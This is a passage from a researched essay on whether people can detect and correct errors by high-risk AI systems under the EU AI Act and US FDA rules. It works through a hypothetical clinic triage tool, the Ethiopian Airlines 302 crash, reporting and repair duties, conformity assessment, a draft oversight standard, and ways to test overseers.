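The remedy depends on why doctors leave errors uncorrected. If they don't notice the errors, a better display or a lighter workload may help. If they notice but defer to the machine, they may need a clear right to override it without having to justify themselves. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by asking participants "Do you think this output is wrong?" before asking for their decision, although the question might make them more suspicious than they would be at work.

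Nearly all of these experiments also made correction easy. A participant who doubted the AI could enter a different answer without asking a supervisor, and no patient was getting worse in the meantime. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about the case of the nurse with the locked queue.

### A malfunction that pilots stopped but could not undo

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The plane, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had a flight-control software function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS was conventional automation rather than AI. Ethiopia's accident investigators found that a faulty sensor reading had triggered it repeatedly, although the plane's angle was normal.

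The pilots realised that something was wrong with the trim, the setting of the horizontal tail surface that helps hold the nose up or down. The first officer suggested cutting power to the motor that moves this surface, and the captain agreed. This was part of the prescribed procedure, and it stopped MCAS.

But the tail surface stayed where MCAS had left it, still forcing the nose down. With the motor off, the pilots had to move the surface with a hand wheel, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The flight data indicate that they then switched the motor back on, presumably to use the electric trim. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane hit the ground about three minutes after they first switched the motor off.

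American investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part, but they argued that the crew also contributed by leaving the engines at high thrust and using the electric trim too little. If they are right, the pilots could have corrected the error early on but lost the chance as the plane gained speed. On either account, the pilots had detected the malfunction and identified the part of the plane involved before they ran out of ways to fix it.

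The cut-off switch worked, so a test of whether the pilots could stop the software would have found no fault. Article 14(4)(e) also requires the system to halt in a safe state. A clinic that switches off its triage tool faces a milder version of the same problem, because messages the tool has already marked as routine stay in the routine queue until somebody reads them.

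## Who must be able to repair a faulty system

A nurse who moves the Tylenol message to the urgent queue has used the powers that Article 14(4) gives her, but she hasn't changed the tool. The AI Act and the FDA's rules leave changing the tool to its manufacturer. This is defensible if the manufacturer learns of the error and somebody protects patients until the manufacturer acts. Suppose the clinic's nurses have now overridden the "routine" label on four messages from pregnant patients who named a painkiller.

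### How the error reaches the company in the EU

The table sets out who must act under the AI Act, and when.

| Who acts | Trigger | Required action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Article 26(5) | Reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk | Suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | Without undue delay |
| Clinic, Article 26(5) | A serious incident | Inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
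| Provider, Article 73 | A serious incident that the system probably caused | Report it, then investigate and correct | 15 days for the report, 10 after a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Provider, Article 20(1) | Reason to think that the system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Immediately |
| Provider, Article 20(2) | Knowledge that the system presents a risk | Investigate the causes and inform the authority | Immediately |
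| Authority, Article 79 | A finding that the system breaches the Act | Order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it | At most 15 working days for the company to comply |

The clinic's first duty depends on whether the triage tool presents a "risk". The Act takes the term's meaning from product-safety law, where a product presents a risk if it could cause more harm than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A single wrong label probably doesn't meet that test, since every triage tool makes mistakes, but the same wrong label on four possible emergencies probably does.

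The clinic must then suspend the tool even if nobody knows why it fails. This protects patients during the repair, but the European Commission's *Article 26* text refers to suspending "that system" and doesn't mention partial suspension. A clinic that withheld only pregnant patients' messages from the tool would have to argue that the remaining use was safe. A manager who would lose the whole tool also has a motive not to conclude that there is a risk.

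The clinic can't recognise a pattern unless somebody counts the overrides. Article 26 requires the clinic to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, but doesn't expressly require it to review them. The clinic must, however, monitor the tool following the provider's instructions, so the company could largely solve this problem by instructing clinics to review their overrides every week and send it the results.

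The company must also look for problems itself. The European Commission's *Article 72* text requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data "may be provided by deployers", but this wording does not give the company a right to data on every clinic's overrides. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the main obligations for Annex III systems begin.

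The European Commission's *Article 20* text requires the company to take corrective action "immediately" if it has reason to think the tool breaches the Act. Collecting data, retraining the model and testing it takes time, but the company can immediately disable the tool, or send every message from a pregnant patient to a nurse unsorted while it works on a better repair. Under the Act's definitions, withdrawal only stops further supply, so it wouldn't help this clinic on its own. A recall covers tools already in use and can consist of disabling them remotely.

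Article 20(1) applies when a system breaches the Act, and a serious error isn't necessarily a breach. If the company's documentation accurately states that the tool misses one emergency in five, the company may argue that the tool complies. Article 20(2) still requires the company to investigate a known risk, but doesn't separately require a repair. The European Commission's *Article 82* text fills this gap by letting an authority demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

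### Near misses and serious incidents

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. But an incident counts as serious under the AI Act only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a nurse gets the pregnant woman to hospital in time, there is no serious incident to report, so effective oversight can leave the authorities unaware that the system is faulty.

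Suppose the clinic receives two such messages a month, the nurses catch 90% of them, and a quarter of those they miss end in serious harm. On average, the first serious incident comes with the 40th message, after 20 months. By then the nurses have corrected about 36 identical errors, none of which triggered an incident report. If 50 clinics used the tool and sent the company their overrides, it would receive about 90 examples in the first month.

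The problem is smaller if the tool is a medical device. In that case, the European Commission's *Article 73* text limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights law and leaves injuries to the EU's medical device rules. Those rules have a wider definition of a serious incident, which includes events that might have led to death or serious harm, so the company might have to report Tuesday's near miss.

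Once the company has reported an incident, it must investigate without delay, and its investigation must include corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could slow the company down, although it does not have to wait for their permission. It could also keep a copy of the faulty version.

### How far the authorities' deadlines reach

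Most of the fixed deadlines apply to reports. The main repair deadline is in the European Commission's *Article 79* text, which gives the company at most 15 working days, or less if other product legislation sets a shorter period. The 15 days start only after the authority has evaluated the tool and found a breach, and Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the tool. After a serious incident report, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days.

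These duties start on different dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* page, the provider's duty to correct starts on the same two dates as Article 14, in December 2027 and August 2028. The site's *Article 73* and *Article 79* pages list 2 August 2026 as the start date for those articles. An authority may therefore have the power to evaluate a tool before most of the requirements the tool must meet take effect.

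For medical devices, some of the duties may never apply in full. A new Article 2(13), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit specific duties in a range of articles, including Articles 14 and 20. It may do this only where existing product law protects people at least as well, and it must specify the limits by 2 August 2027.

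### When a repair needs a new conformity assessment

A company that repairs its system must repeat the conformity assessment if the repair is a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee or plan for and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Retraining the clinic's tool on messages from pregnant patients wouldn't change its purpose. It is less clear whether the repair "affects" compliance, because the word, read literally, could cover improvements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) draws on the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the level of risk. On that approach, a repair that helps the tool catch more emergencies and does no harm elsewhere should escape reassessment,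 but one that doubles the urgent queue might not, because nurses would take longer to reach the real emergencies. Under the guide, even after a substantial modification, a company needn't repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

Schnurr also gives an example in which repairing one system may make others perform worse. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. But the other two were tested with the old scores, so they may now perform worse even though nobody has changed them. The update may not be a substantial modification of any one system, so the law might not require anybody to reassess the combination.

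The prospect of reassessment may discourage repairs. This effect is particularly strong for Annex III systems that reach the market before the high-risk requirements apply, because most of them come under those requirements only if they are substantially modified. A thorough repair to an old triage tool could make it subject to Article 14 for the first time, which the company could avoid by leaving the tool faulty.

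Clinics have similar cause for caution, since anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. A clinic can send some messages straight to nurses without this risk, because that leaves the tool unchanged. It is less clear whether lowering the tool's threshold for "urgent" counts as a substantial modification, even if the clinic does it through a settings menu that the company supplies. Schnurr treats a similar adjustment to hiring software as a grey area and asks the Commission for examples of changes that do and don't count.

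Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by planning updates before the original assessment. If that assessment covers quarterly retraining within stated limits, retraining within those limits isn't a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that authorities might periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. These checks would stop a company from changing its tool completely in small steps, but would add work for companies that update often.

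### The same error in the United States

In the United States, the clinic may have no duty to tell anybody. FDA rules require hospitals and many outpatient facilities to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but not malfunctions. The rules exempt physicians' offices. A nurse can still voluntarily report the four messages to the company or the FDA.

If she does, and the tool is a medical device, the company has to decide whether to tell the FDA. It must report a malfunction within 30 days of learning of it if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The near miss is therefore reportable if it was a malfunction, meaning that the device failed to meet its specifications or to perform as intended. But a company whose specifications allow for some missed emergencies might argue that the tool was working normally.

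The company must also deal with the fault itself. The Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Under the standard, a *corrective action* removes the cause of a problem that has already occurred, and a *preventive action* removes the cause of one that might occur. Retraining the tool on the messages it got wrong would be corrective, while checking whether it also fails when patients with chest pain mention an antacid would be preventive.

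The standard requires a company taking corrective action to review the problem, including any complaints, determine its cause, decide what to do, and do it without undue delay. The company must then verify that the action hasn't harmed the product's safety or performance, and review whether it worked. In the terms used for steering, the company has to look for both corrections and disruptions, but the standard doesn't specify how many of either are acceptable.

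The US rules thus require someone at the manufacturer to find an explanation. The AI Act similarly has the provider investigate the causes of a known risk, with the clinic's help if the clinic reported it. This division makes sense because a nurse can protect a patient without knowing why the label is wrong, but a company that doesn't know the cause may retrain the tool on Tylenol and leave the same fault in place for ibuprofen.

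When a company changes a medical device already in use to reduce a risk to health, FDA rules call the change a *correction*, or a *removal* if the device leaves the place of use. A software update delivered over the internet can be a correction. The company must report a correction or removal within 10 working days of starting it, but this deadline doesn't limit how long the company takes to start. The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, but companies begin most recalls themselves.

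A major change to a device can need new FDA authorisation, which could delay a repair as a new conformity assessment could. Since 2022, US law has let companies get approval for some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes later without a new submission.

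The triage company could, for example, have a plan that lets it retrain the tool on new messages, as long as the new version catches at least as many emergencies in every group of patients and raises no more than a set number of false alarms. It could repair the painkiller fault under that plan. But if the best repair were to give the tool access to patients' records, which the plan didn't mention, the company might need to apply again. Advance approval works best for the kinds of faults the company expected, but unexpected faults are often the ones overseers have to catch.

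### When the fault is in another company's model

If the triage company built its tool on another firm's closed model, it can't retrain that model. But the model is only one part of the system it sells. The company could add a rule that sends every message from a pregnant patient to a nurse, change the instructions it gives the model, check the labels with a second classifier, or switch to another model. These are all system corrections, since each can stop the error from recurring. The company could also stop offering the tool. Building on a closed model therefore doesn't excuse the company from Article 20, but it makes the repair cruder, because a rule can cover only the groups and symptoms that somebody thought to include.

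The company has to rely mainly on Article 25(4) for help from the model's owner. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that the European Parliament's negotiators provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend cooperation duties to the makers of general-purpose models. The amended Article 25(4) now names AI models.

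Under a good agreement, the model's owner would warn the triage company before an update, share what it knows about the model's failures and answer questions after an incident. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists information of this kind, including incidents involving the same model in other companies' products. Knowing about those incidents could be especially valuable. If a hospital chain had already found that the model underrates headaches in pregnancy, the triage company could repair its tool before its own nurses noticed the problem.

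But Article 25(4) leaves several gaps. It doesn't expressly require the model's owner to repair the model, and a small company can hardly negotiate such a duty with a large one. Schnurr points out that suppliers have no separate duty to assist an investigation under Article 73, so their help depends on what Article 25(4) covers. The triage company must keep the logs it controls, but the model's owner may hold the records that would show what went wrong. If the company buys from an intermediary, it may have no contract with the model's owner.

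Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a contract with the provider for the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but would not protect a supplier that knew of such a use and accepted it. He wants these limits because the rules for high-risk systems could otherwise spread to every search engine or database that an AI system consults. This worry is reasonable for a search engine, but less so for the model that decides whether a headache is urgent. If model owners routinely ruled out medical use, companies like this one would have to find a different supplier or manage without help. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others, although he alone is responsible for its conclusions.

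Under Article 25(2), the original provider of an AI system has a related duty to help a company that makes the system high-risk. Since the 2026 amendment, this help must include, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This would benefit a triage company that had adapted a general-purpose chatbot. But the list doesn't include repairs, and the duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

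The Commission also has direct powers over model owners, which under Article 93 of the Act can extend to withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model. It is unlikely to use them over a problem with one clinic's queue.

### Dividing the work of correction

A good reason not to let nurses repair the tool is that a nurse who changed its behaviour after one bad message could make it worse for patients she never sees. The manufacturer can test a repair on thousands of messages and deliver it to every clinic. It can also notice a fault that looks like bad luck at any single clinic. Manufacturers of cars and pacemakers repair their products for the same reasons, and people still regard drivers and patients as having control even though they can't redesign the brakes or the battery.

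The case against this division is that each step can fail. The nurse may not report her override, the clinic may not pass it on, the company may classify it as expected performance, and the model's owner may not reply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones have, an override leads to a repair only 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). Until the fault is repaired, the nurse has to catch every recurrence. If she misses one, she may become the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a fault that other people had known about for months.

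How serious this is depends largely on how long the repair takes. With two such messages a month and a 90% chance of catching each, the nurses will miss at least one with the following probabilities:

- 19% if the repair takes one month (1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>)
- 47% if it takes three months (1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>)
- 72% if it takes six months (1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>)

Training the nurses to catch 95% would lower the six-month figure to 46%, about the same improvement as repairing the tool in three months. Suspending the tool for these patients would immediately remove the danger from its labels, provided the nurses had time to read the messages.

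An overseer who can correct only individual cases therefore has enough power to satisfy Article 14, which doesn't mention retraining. But her power to stop the tool matters more once the error has recurred, because the clinic is then relying on her to compensate for a known fault. If she can override labels but her manager can restart the tool unchanged every morning, the division of labour has lost its main safeguard. Article 26(5) forbids the manager to restart it when it may present a risk, so the two articles work much better together than Article 14 does alone.

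There is little evidence on how long repairs take. Most of the AI Act's duties to correct high-risk systems haven't begun to apply. The FDA's public recall database records when a company began a recall and when the agency closed it, but the agency may close a recall long after the repair. The database also doesn't show when a user first noticed the fault, so nobody can calculate how long overseers were compensating for the error.

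The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case from outside AI. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, American regulators ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond, including using the cut-off switches. Boeing was working on a software repair but hadn't delivered it when flight 302 crashed, more than four months after the first crash. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, and the American authorities didn't clear it to fly again until November 2020.

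A company that makes triage software can update it in an afternoon, so it may repair faults much faster than Boeing can. But it still has to find the cause and test the new version, and months may pass before anyone at a clinic reports the fault.

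## What conformity assessment checks today

A conformity assessment takes place before any clinic uses the triage tool, so it is the first chance to discover that nurses miss the tool's mistakes. Who carries out the assessment depends on the system's purpose.

### Three routes to the market

For most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and education, Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider assess its own AI system. Annex VI sets out this procedure, called *internal control*. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, uses its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks that it developed the AI system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company has to examine the AI system before it is sold, although an authority can ask for the documentation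 later.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand more evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. According to a recital in the 2026 amendment, biometrics are the only Annex III use for which notified bodies currently have a role.

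A provider of biometric systems can choose internal control instead of outside assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover the high-risk requirements. It can't do this until the Official Journal cites a standard on human oversight, unless the Commission issues its own "common specifications" to fill the gap. Once such a standard is cited, even a face recognition system could reach the market without an outside check that people can oversee it.

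AI in medical devices and other products covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I goes through the product's usual conformity assessment. The amended Article 43(3) adds the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to that assessment. It also applies the part of Annex VII that allows a notified body to demand further tests.

The clinic's tool might fall under two of these routes, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and the tool may also be a medical device. Since the 2026 amendment, the device procedure takes priority when both apply. If the tool isn't a device, the company does its own assessment.

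Under internal control, the seller of a hiring system decides for itself whether recruiters can oversee it. Hiring software therefore gets a lighter check than medical software, even though the evidence that people can oversee it is hardly better. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals in human resources and banking followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

### Whether Article 14 applies to medical AI

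In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of EU medical device law that would have moved devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the high-risk requirements apply to Section B products only if a further Commission act applies them. Under the proposal, the Commission would only have to take those requirements into account when adopting such acts, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

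*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry association MedTech Europe, defends the move by arguing that the risk from medical AI is inseparable from the risk of the device. A company that sells software for detecting cancer must already show that the software is clinically valid and monitor it after sale. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it.

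Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May 2026 to leave devices in Section A. Article 14 will therefore apply directly to high-risk medical AI from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission uses its new power to limit specific duties where device law protects people equally well. The complaint about a separate procedure is now much weaker, since one assessment covers both laws. Companies still have to meet two sets of requirements, and MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* describes the reform of device law as critical to addressing the remaining concerns. The European Parliament planned to vote on that reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

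A move to Section B would not necessarily abolish the requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery there, but it also requires the Commission to write the relevant high-risk requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. A similar obligation for devices would preserve most of Article 14 in another law. A duty only to take the requirements into account would be much weaker, because the Commission could consider a rule, such as the one on automation bias, and then leave it out.

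### What the documentation must contain

Whichever route a system takes, the assessment relies on technical documentation, which must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. As the German engineering association VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) notes, point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

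The annex refers to the measures "needed" under Article 14, so the triage company could argue that it satisfies this point by explaining why nurses need an override button and a key to the scores. It would then have assessed which measures to include, but not how well nurses perform with them.

The file must also describe how the company tested the system and the metrics it used to measure compliance, and it must contain signed and dated test reports. Annex IV doesn't require a trial with nurses, but if the company has run one, the results belong in the file. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the whole file, and notified bodies have to accept it, so how much those companies write about oversight will depend partly on what the form requires.

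### Whether any provision requires a trial with overseers

No provision of the AI Act expressly requires a trial with human overseers. The closest is Article 9, on risk management, which requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. The testing must ensure that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14. VDE also describes human oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify.

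Article 9's requirements here depend on how one reads Article 14. On the narrow reading, it would be enough for a technician to click the override a thousand times and confirm that the message moves to the urgent queue each time. But if Article 14 requires demonstrated ability, which fits its wording better, the company can't ensure compliance without observing people like the nurses who will use the tool. This is a fairly good argument that the Act already requires some kind of human trial, but no court has endorsed it, and under internal control the company chooses which reading to apply.

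Article 60 allows but does not require providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, either alone or with a future deployer such as the clinic. The 2026 amendment extended this option from Annex III systems to medical devices and other products in Section A.

The current rules may even discourage trials. Suppose two companies sell equally good triage tools. One runs a trial, finds that nurses catch two of every ten emergencies that the tool marks as routine, and has to put the report in its file. The other tests only the button, so its file contains only good results. A notified body could object to the second file and ask for a trial. Under internal control, nobody outside the company reviews the file before the product goes on sale.

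### A checklist for hiring software

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) shows how a careful provider might prepare its file. The researchers worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of 94 items with 488 guiding questions. Developers answer the questions with evidence such as test results and risk analyses, and a compliance team uses the answers to judge whether the system satisfies every item.

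Their worked example concerns software that scores how well candidates match a job. It includes one question for each article, and three of these bear on correction:

- *Interpreting scores.* What information and tools does the provider supply so that overseers can interpret the outputs? Recruiters who understand a score may detect errors and override the recommendation. The suggested evidence is the output of interpretation techniques.
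- *Recognising risk.* Which outputs or patterns does the provider treat as signs that the system may be presenting a risk? Suggested evidence includes logs, tools that detect bias and automatic alerts.
- *Failures elsewhere.* Has the provider identified events in other companies' systems that could cause errors in its own? It can point to fallback mechanisms, monitoring and procedures for controlling versions.

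These are sensible questions, and the second could reveal a pattern that no recruiter would see in a single application. But a provider could answer all three without observing a recruiter. A printout showing that ten years of sales experience raised a candidate's score is evidence that the software can produce explanations, but not that a recruiter who reads them will reject a wrong score. The 101 radiologists in the experiment followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw detailed reasoning as when they saw hardly any.

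Punzi and colleagues are more concerned that a company that builds its software on another firm's model is legally responsible for the conformity assessment, while the model's owner has to give it only part of the documentation that the owner must provide to the authorities. The company can add evidence about which features influenced a score if the model is open, but may have little to offer beyond the outputs if it is closed.

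This is an obstacle to explaining outputs, but a much smaller one to testing people. To find out whether recruiters notice and change wrong scores, the company needs recruiters, applications and scores it knows are wrong.

### The draft European standard

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. Their draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In February VDE had still expected oversight to share a standard with logging and transparency.

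The draft is about 30 pages long and contains both requirements and guidance. According to the British Standards Institution's consultation page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it isn't specific to any sector.

The table sorts the relevant headings from the contents list that DIN makes public by the ability they most closely concern.

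| Ability | Headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Detection | Retrospective review measures; alert-triggered intervention measures; continuous monitoring measures; awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Explanation | Output interpretation support for designated persons; training material for designated persons |
| Output correction | Reaction timeframe; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention; disregard; override; reverse; safe state transition |
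| System correction | None |

The match is loose, since an alert-triggered measure involves both detection and intervention, and training could help with any ability. But the draft has a separate clause for each method of correction listed in Article 14(4)(d), and another for the safe state in point (e). An assessor who followed this structure would at least have to consider reversal separately from override.

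The heading on reaction timeframes is promising because Article 14(4) sets no deadline for correcting an output. But the heading alone does not make clear whether the clause requires the provider to work out how long a nurse has to act and show that she can act within that time, or only to write down a figure.

"Testing for automation bias" is even harder to interpret. It could mean testing how nurses handle wrong labels, or having experts review the screen design. The test might have a pass mark, or the provider might judge the result. The clauses on awareness of the bias and testing for it take up less than a page in total, so they can't be nearly as detailed as the FDA's guidance on human factors validation. They could refer to another document for the method or let the provider choose one.

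The clauses on biometric identification are longer and include one on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". Seeing the confidence score could lead both reviewers to the same mistake, but the heading doesn't show whether the clause requires the provider to hide the score or to measure how often both reviewers are wrong on the same case.

The draft standard does not yet give a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC must first address the comments and approve a final text, and the Commission must then cite it in the Official Journal. An annex lists which AI Act requirements the draft's clauses are meant to cover.

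ISO/IEC 42105 will offer guidance on human oversight of AI systems. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) invited comments on the draft until 16 February 2026. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including whether an operator can observe a system's state and how control passes between machine and person. Both may help engineers, but neither gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

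### A function that exists, works and helps

An override exists if there is a button for it, and it works technically if clicking the button moves the message. Overseers use it successfully if they override wrong labels in time and leave most correct labels unchanged. The table shows which of these conditions each check covers.

| Check | The function exists | It works technically | Overseers succeed with it |
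|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control | The provider checks | The provider checks | Only if the provider thinks Article 14 requires this |
| Notified body, for biometric systems | Checked from the documentation | Checked from test reports, with power to demand more | Only if the body asks for a trial |
| Medical device procedure | Checked from the documentation | Checked from test reports, with power to demand more | Partly, through usability tests |
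| Recruitment checklist, in its worked example | Asks for evidence | Asks for some evidence | No evidence from recruiters suggested |
| Draft standard | Has clauses on disregard, override, reverse and safe state | Calls these clauses "functional requirements" | Has a short clause on testing for automation bias |

Medical devices get the most thorough check. EU device law requires makers to reduce the risk of use errors, and makers commonly support this with usability tests that resemble the FDA's. These tests have the same weakness as the American ones, because a maker can run them without including a single wrong output. A notified body could ask for a test that includes them, but it doesn't have to.

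Checking that a function exists and works is still worthwhile. It would catch a stop button that freezes the screen, or an override that changes a message's label without moving the message. Such checks cost less than a human trial, and their results don't depend on how tired a nurse is. A clinic with a heavier workload than the trial's may get worse results.

But an assessor can learn little from either check about whether people will succeed. In the study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they could reject any of them.

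### Leaving the details to standards

There are good reasons not to write the missing test into the Act itself. A single law can't set one suitable catch rate for both a surgical monitor and a hiring tool, and legislators would struggle to keep a test method up to date. The European Commission's *standardisation request ai act main document and annexes* describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based, and argues that they help companies, particularly small ones, compete on equal terms. The standards are voluntary, so a company with a better method can use it and demonstrate compliance another way.

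The Commission's argument also supports human trials. A performance-based standard sets a result and lets companies decide how to reach it. For the triage tool, the relevant result is the share of wrong labels that nurses correct in time. A standard that listed buttons and manual topics would prescribe the means without measuring the result.

Relying on standards has caused delay, however. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk obligations, cites the late preparation of standards as one reason. Standards also leave decisions about acceptable risk to private organisations whose work is hard for outsiders to follow. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. Anyone can read the headings of prEN 18229-3, but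 DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft. BSI's consultation page showed four comments.

In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed. She investigates complaints about EU institutions, and this one came from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). The group wanted the technical committees' minutes and working documents to be public, and a better balance of interests among the people who write the standards.

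The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the case page that carries the reply of the European Commission (2026). During the inquiry, Anjinho (2026) had arranged for her staff to ask whether the Commission can legally require more transparency from the standards bodies. If it can't, her request may achieve little.

Confidentiality may help committee members speak more frankly, and it helps protect the document sales that partly fund standards bodies. But it is harder to justify when a standard helps decide whether a product complies with the law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. That case concerned finished standards, however. If a committee weakened the clause on testing for automation bias before publication, outsiders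 might never learn why.

The Commission is supposed to review each standard before citing it, to guard against weak ones. The European Ombudsman asked which criteria the Commission would apply, whether it had the expertise in-house, and whether it would replace a deficient standard with its own common specifications. For human oversight, that expertise would have to include testing people as well as software.

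## How each ability could be tested separately

An assessor who wants to know whether nurses can oversee the triage tool could use a checklist of features or watch nurses use the tool. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe checklists and experiments as the two ends of a range and expect compliance testing to fall somewhere along it.

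Their sample checklist covers whether the overseer knows about her tendency to trust AI too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An assessor could complete such a list in an afternoon. But one could always add more items, such as the overseer's skills or the length of her shift, and a system could pass every item while its overseers missed most errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, includes a more ambitious item, whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, but an assessor might tick it after reading the manual or after watching fifty nurses.

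In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the overseers detected bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode correctly. This would provide real evidence, but it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when the checklist is inconclusive.

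That condition is too lenient, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The clinic with the locked queue might pass easily, since its software has an override, the manual explains it and the nurses are trained. A better way to save money is to divide the experiment into small tests of each ability and run the cheapest first. If nurses can't move a message even after being told its label is wrong, there is little point in measuring how often they notice wrong labels.

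Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight as one of the field's open problems. Detection has the most established testing methods. The tests of explanation and correction proposed here combine published ideas in a new way and have not been tried.

### A study that followed errors through each stage

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) shows why it helps to record more than the final result. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills used an AI agent to write short programs. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a deliberately planted defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The researchers traced how far participants got in the 71 tasks with planted defects and usable results.

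| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Participant checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

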